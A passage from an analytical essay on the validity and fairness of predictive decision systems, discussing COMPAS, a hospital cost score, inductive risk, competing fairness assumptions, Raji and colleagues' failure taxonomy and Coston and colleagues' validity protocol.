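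The definition is clear, but it fits predictive systems badly. An arrest next year cannot cause a risk score today. A defender would have to say that COMPAS measures a present disposition to offend and that this disposition causes the facts used to calculate the score. One of those facts is the defendant's age, and it is hard to believe that a disposition to offend causes that. Some bad labels also satisfy the definition. Illness does make patients cost more, so a cost score could qualify as a measure of illness. Someone would still have to test it for bias, because it gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

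In 2012, the educational measurement researcher Gregory Cizek took a middle position. He separated what a score means from the justification for using it, and argued that the two need different kinds of evidence, which cannot be combined. Excellent evidence that a housing score predicts evictions does not make up for a bad reason to use it. The best reply is that people rarely need to know what a score means except for some use, and the use determines which meaning they have to defend. The American hospitals' score predicted cost well, which became a problem only because hospitals used it to find sick patients.

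The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional bodies, mostly follows Messick. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and it lists the consequences of testing as one of five sources of validity evidence. It also distinguishes consequences that bear on validity from those that bear only on social policy.

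In practice the three camps would handle most complaints the same way. They would all want someone to repair a measurement if a fault in it causes harm, and they would want an argument about a score's use if the score is accurate but still causes harm. They disagree mainly about how much of this work to call validation.

### How much evidence is enough

A different argument holds that even the most technical part of validation involves value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted more certainty that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

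In Wisconsin, for example, the estimated effect of a high-risk label was positive but uncertain. For someone who started with no view about the size of the effect, the figures imply about a 92% chance that the label helped. That would be more than enough to justify a free offer of tutoring, but not enough if the label led teachers to give up on some students.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report the 92% and let schools decide. That is good advice, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists also face inductive risk much earlier in their work. In studies of dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide has to lean towards false alarms or missed cancers. ProPublica's reporters faced similar choices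 when they matched defendants to court records and decided which arrests to count.

In 2014 the BBC found that some international students in Britain were paying other people to sit their English exams. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exams, used voice recognition software to look for more cases. According to Raji and colleagues, the software classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable", and the Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 people were wrongly accused. Even the lower figure is serious when an error can make someone lose their visa, but the same software might have been adequate for choosing whom to invite to a second exam.

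So nobody can declare a system valid enough without judging how bad its errors would be. Douglas argues that values may set how much evidence people should demand, but may not replace that evidence. An official who wants a fraud model to work, or who hates it, may not treat that feeling as evidence about whether it works.

### Constructs that contain a judgement

Some constructs are defined partly by value judgments. A county cannot define neglect without deciding what parents owe their children, and a university cannot define merit without deciding what it should reward. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness, which they treat as a construct whose meaning people dispute.

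Suppose one county counts leaving a ten-year-old alone every afternoon as neglect, and another does not. Both try the same score on the same 1,000 families, and it flags 150. Of these, 120 meet the stricter county's definition of neglect and 50 meet the other's, so the score is correct for 80% of the flagged families under the first definition and 33% under the second. The counties could not determine which definition to adopt by collecting more data.

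Officials who disagree about the definition can still agree on both percentages. They make the value judgement when they choose what to predict, and after that they can count how often the predictions are right. The danger is that nobody notices the choice. A vendor that advertises "80% accuracy at detecting neglect" has taken a position on how parents should behave, and a county that buys the product may adopt that position without discussing it.

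### What a fairness metric assumes about the data

Fairness also depends on validity. Test researchers call an exam question biased if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To find such a question, they need to identify people of equal ability, so they have to trust some measure of ability before they can test for bias.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out the general problem in a 2016 paper on the "(im)possibility" of fairness, which distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about, the data that stand in for those qualities, and the decisions. Nobody observes the qualities directly, so anyone who wants a fair decision has to assume something about how the data relate to them. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that recorded differences between people reflect real ones. Another, "we're all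 equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter and any recorded gap between them comes from how the data were produced. The paper proves that a procedure can guarantee fairness under one assumption and fail under the other.

The two districts with a diabetes programme illustrate this. In North, 20% of patients had a diagnosis, and in South 12% did. An auditor who trusted the records would find equal error rates and approve the score. An auditor who assumed equal health would object that the hospital offered places to 23% of patients in North but only 18% in South. The second auditor was right, because 200 people in each district had diabetes. If South had contained only 120 people with diabetes, giving both districts the same number of places would have sent more places to healthy people.

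Amsterdam made this choice without much discussion. Its analysts reweighted the training data so that Western and non-Western applicants had the same share of cases "worth investigating". This assumed that the two groups deserved investigation equally often, which may have been correct but which nobody had checked.

The two assumptions are extremes, and the truth often lies between them. They are factual claims, so better measurement can sometimes settle which is closer to the truth, as blood tests would in the two districts. Where no better measurement exists, as with unrecorded crime, people tend to choose the assumption that suits their values. They should at least report how their conclusion would change under the other one.

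### Fair predictions and fair allocations

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) proposes a different division. A system first predicts something and then applies a rule to the prediction. A bank, for instance, might estimate that an applicant has a 15% chance of default and approve the loan because it lends to anyone below 30%. The predictions are unfair if their errors fall systematically on one group, and the rule is unfair if it would distribute the benefit or burden wrongly even when every prediction was correct.

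In one of Beigang's examples, police monitor former offenders whose predicted risk of a new crime is above 70%. The model uses only where people live, and gives everyone in one area a risk of 20% and everyone in another a risk of 80%. The example has four white and four non-white people, and two in each group go on to offend. Among those who do not, the average predicted risk is 20% for the white people and 50% for the non-white people. The predictions are biased, so the police need a better model, but the 70% rule needs no change if one accepts that monitoring should fall on people who will offend.

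In the other example, a university uses a model to predict which applicants will get good grades, and admits those applicants. The model assigns an 80% chance of success to everyone who would succeed and a 40% chance to everyone who would not, so its predictions are equally accurate for people with and without dyslexia. The university admits two of four applicants without dyslexia and one of four with it. Someone who thinks dyslexia should not affect admission will object, and better predictions will not resolve that objection. Beigang suggests a lower admission threshold for dyslexic applicants.

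That remedy does not work well in Beigang's own data. The three rejected dyslexic applicants have the same score, so a lower threshold would admit all of them or none. The university could draw lots for one more place, but the model, which has been right every time, predicts that the winner would get poor grades. The extra place does that student little good unless the university also provides support, or unless its grades are a poor measure of success for people with dyslexia, which is a question of validity.

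Critics of equal selection rates complain that the standard would forbid a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Beigang replies that the standard applies to how goods are handed out, so a perfect prediction can coexist with a rule that equalises selection rates. But separating prediction from allocation does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica's error rates and the company's predictive values both compare predictions with what happened, so both concern prediction. Beigang also notes that calling a prediction biased presupposes an accessible truth to compare it with, which nobody has for offending.

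The choice of target raises questions of both validity and allocation. In another of Beigang's examples, an employer correctly predicts that the children of long-serving staff will be more profitable employees, since their parents can help them settle in. Few children of recent immigrants have this advantage. People who believe in equal opportunity for equal talent would still say that profitability is the wrong basis for hiring. An auditor could describe the hospitals' score either as an invalid measure of need or as a valid forecast of something that should not decide who gets a nurse, and in both cases the remedy is a new target.

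### The case for validity first

The two questions therefore influence each other, but an agency still has to choose which to ask first. Coston and colleagues propose that developers first ask whether they can turn the decision, or part of it, into a prediction problem for which they have suitable data. If they can, they should ask whether the model fits the values of the people concerned, and then what will happen over time as the setting changes.

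Validity comes first mainly because an invalid measure makes the later answers unreliable, as the eviction orders and diabetes diagnoses showed. Raji and colleagues add that checking validity first can avoid years of argument over whether a product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh. People who disagree about almost everything else may still agree that a product has failed an accuracy test.

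The law can also be simpler when the complaint is that a tool does not work. Raji and colleagues note that American consumer protection law already forbids misleading claims about products, and that the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive. Warranty law and product liability may apply too, although no court had yet reached a product liability verdict over defective software when they wrote. Discrimination cases become easier for plaintiffs when an employer cannot show that a tool predicts anything.

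Raji and colleagues studied how systems fail, starting with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They kept the 283 in which the technology was said to use AI, machine learning or data and its own failure caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case with a cause and merged the tags over several rounds until four groups remained.

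| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Science has discredited the idea, or nobody has the data the task needs. | Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and these do not exist. |
| Engineering failures | Developers choose a poor design, carry it out badly or leave out safeguards. | Idaho's formula for disability support rested on data so faulty that its makers discarded two thirds of the records. |
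| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or staff use it in unexpected ways. | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. |
| Communication failures | Sellers invent or exaggerate what a product can do. | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping, but dozens of accountants did most of the work. |

The scheme is useful for finding faults, but it does not measure how common they are, because the database collects controversies rather than a sample of systems in use. Nearly two thirds of the incidents did not meet the criteria, and some of those may have involved technology that worked as intended but still did harm.

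The scheme also involves values. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of a working product and find problems with each. Fitness for the intended use fails because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims fails because the vendor may have promised too little. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected would bring in all the ethical questions they want to postpone. They also concede that some arguments against "impossible" tasks rest on morally contested grounds, and that design choices such as whether to avoid false accusations or missed cases are normative. The voice recognition software, one of their examples of bad design, was bad because of how it treated innocent students.

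### When the purpose is the problem

Passing a validity test does not justify a predictive system that serves a bad purpose, and accuracy can make such a system more harmful. For example, a college that wants to get rid of students before they lower its graduation rate will do more damage with an accurate dropout score than with a random one.

Narayanan argues that automated personality tests in hiring would harm candidates even if they produced no group disparities, because performing for a machine and guessing which tricks will earn a good score is demeaning. Employers mostly use these tests to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Narayanan objects partly because the tools do not work, but a valid test would not fully resolve the objection.

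Sometimes a judgement about values shows that no available system could be accurate enough. In a study that Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A court that accepted this result would have no reason to validate its present detention tool again. But the choices were hypothetical, and other ways of comparing jail with crime may produce different thresholds, so courts might reasonably want more evidence before relying on the result.

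Looking at the purpose early can also save money. Suppose a city can hold hearings about a planned system for €10,000, with a 20% chance of abandoning the plan as a result, or run a validation study for €100,000, with a 50% chance. Starting with the hearings has an expected cost of €90,000, since the city will need the study only 80% of the time, compared with €105,000 if it starts with the study. The hearings should therefore come first, even though the study is more likely to stop the project. In Amsterdam, the benefit recipients on the Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot.

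Beigang's division suggests that, before anyone collects data, officials can ask whether they would want the system if its predictions were perfect. If not, they can stop. Detention for predicted crimes might fail this test, depending on one's view of preventive detention, and so might a liver allocation rule that ignores everything after five years. Finding people who are entitled to benefits but have not claimed them would probably pass. If the system passes, officials should test its validity next, and only then compare error rates between groups.

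This order keeps most of what Coston and colleagues want, because officials cannot judge a purpose without saying what they hope to predict and why. It is also easier to defend when critics and supporters disagree sharply. An agency that has already spent two years validating a model has a strong motive to use it, and people who object to its purpose will rightly suspect that their objections are being ignored.

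### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan would go further and stop asking whether algorithms are fair. The "category error" in the essay's title is treating fairness as a statistical property of software, when it belongs to the whole system of rules, officials and software that makes a decision. On this view, error rates can at best alert people to an unfair institution.

Kentucky provides the best evidence for this. After judges there began to see risk scores, those in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than those in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, white and Black defendants benefited about equally, but across the state white defendants benefited more. As an invented example, suppose that judges in a rural county and an urban county each used to release half of all defendants, and that the score recommends release equally often for both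 races. Suppose also that the rural judges now release 68% of defendants and the urban judges 52%.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Before the score, both counties | 650 of 1,300 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| After, rural county | 612 of 900 (68%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| After, urban county | 208 of 400 (52%) | 312 of 600 (52%) |
| After, both counties | 820 of 1,300 (63%) | 380 of 700 (54%) |

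A nine-point gap appears even though neither the score nor any judge treats the races differently. An auditor who examined only the software would miss the gap.

The software still matters in some cases. Changing the label for the American hospitals' score removed most of its racial bias without any reform of the hospitals themselves. Narayanan accepts that a few cases are similar, such as a CV-screening program that Amazon dropped because it favoured men, but thinks they are rare. Narayanan thinks three other causes are more common: institutions that were already failing, a lack of explanations and appeals, and political disagreements that no metric can resolve.

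Amazon's free same-day delivery is an example of the last. In 2016 journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an area that had it. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates older inequalities, but thinks citizens rather than scholars should decide how much responsibility a company has for correcting them.

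The essay also gives a reason to doubt any fixed order of questions. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover how much they care about safety or liberty only by comparing particular policies. A city may approve of a fraud model in principle and change its mind when it sees whom the model flags. Officials therefore need to return to the question of purpose after the first tests, when stopping is still easy. British transplant officials knew of the objection to the five-year limit before their scheme began, but nobody could see its effect on younger patients' waiting times until it was running.

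### A protocol for asking early

Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol of questions to discuss before building or buying a model. They prefer open questions to a checklist, because a checklist implies that an organisation will use the system once every box is ticked. The people answering should include developers, managers, frontline staff and members of the community. Coston and colleagues illustrate the protocol's five parts with invented answers about a child welfare hotline.

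1. *The decision.* Respondents describe the task, its goals and the decisions before and after it. Hotline staff want to investigate a report if a child is in immediate danger or at risk of later harm.
2. *Construct validity.* Respondents imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and write down what they would ask it. Here they might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then list the outcomes in their data and the groups for whom each would differ most from the oracle's answer. Repeat reports are available for every family, but poor families and families of colour get more of them at the same level of danger.
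3. *Internal validity.* Respondents give evidence that each feature plausibly affects the outcome. An earlier finding of neglect may raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother may lower it.
4. *External validity.* Respondents compare the people in the data with the people the model will score. If a state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse halfway through the period, later calls will differ from earlier ones.
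5. *Trade-offs.* Respondents state exactly what the model should add and weigh it against the problems they have found. It might summarise records that staff have no time to read.

The oracle question is the best part of the protocol because it would have exposed the gap between cost and illness at once, without any data. The sketch is deliberately limited. Its first part requires people to state their goals but not to defend them, and its last part weighs validity against benefits such as efficiency. Coston and colleagues expect organisations to combine the protocol with others that deal with values, and they say that good answers alone are not enough to justify a system.

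The researchers had not tried the protocol when they published it in 2022, and they planned to study how practitioners handle validity before they wrote the detailed questions. Some of them later worked with four American public agencies and three advocacy groups to design a fuller set of questions, the *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024). It puts a system's goals and intended use ahead of data and modelling, which fits the argument for considering the purpose first. The agencies' involvement is evidence that agencies want such questions, but it does not show that answering them leads to better decisions.

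Governments have more experience with related assessments. Since 2019, Canada has required its agencies to assess the impact of their algorithms. Britain's Data Ethics Framework includes questions for officials about bias and unintended harm, but Coston and colleagues note that it omits core validity problems such as proxy outcomes.

Writing down a problem does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Amsterdam admitted that its label was open to interpretation and still went ahead with the pilot. Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects, though they warn that reviewers' biases could make its decisions inconsistent. Such a board would have helped in Amsterdam only if it could have stopped the project.
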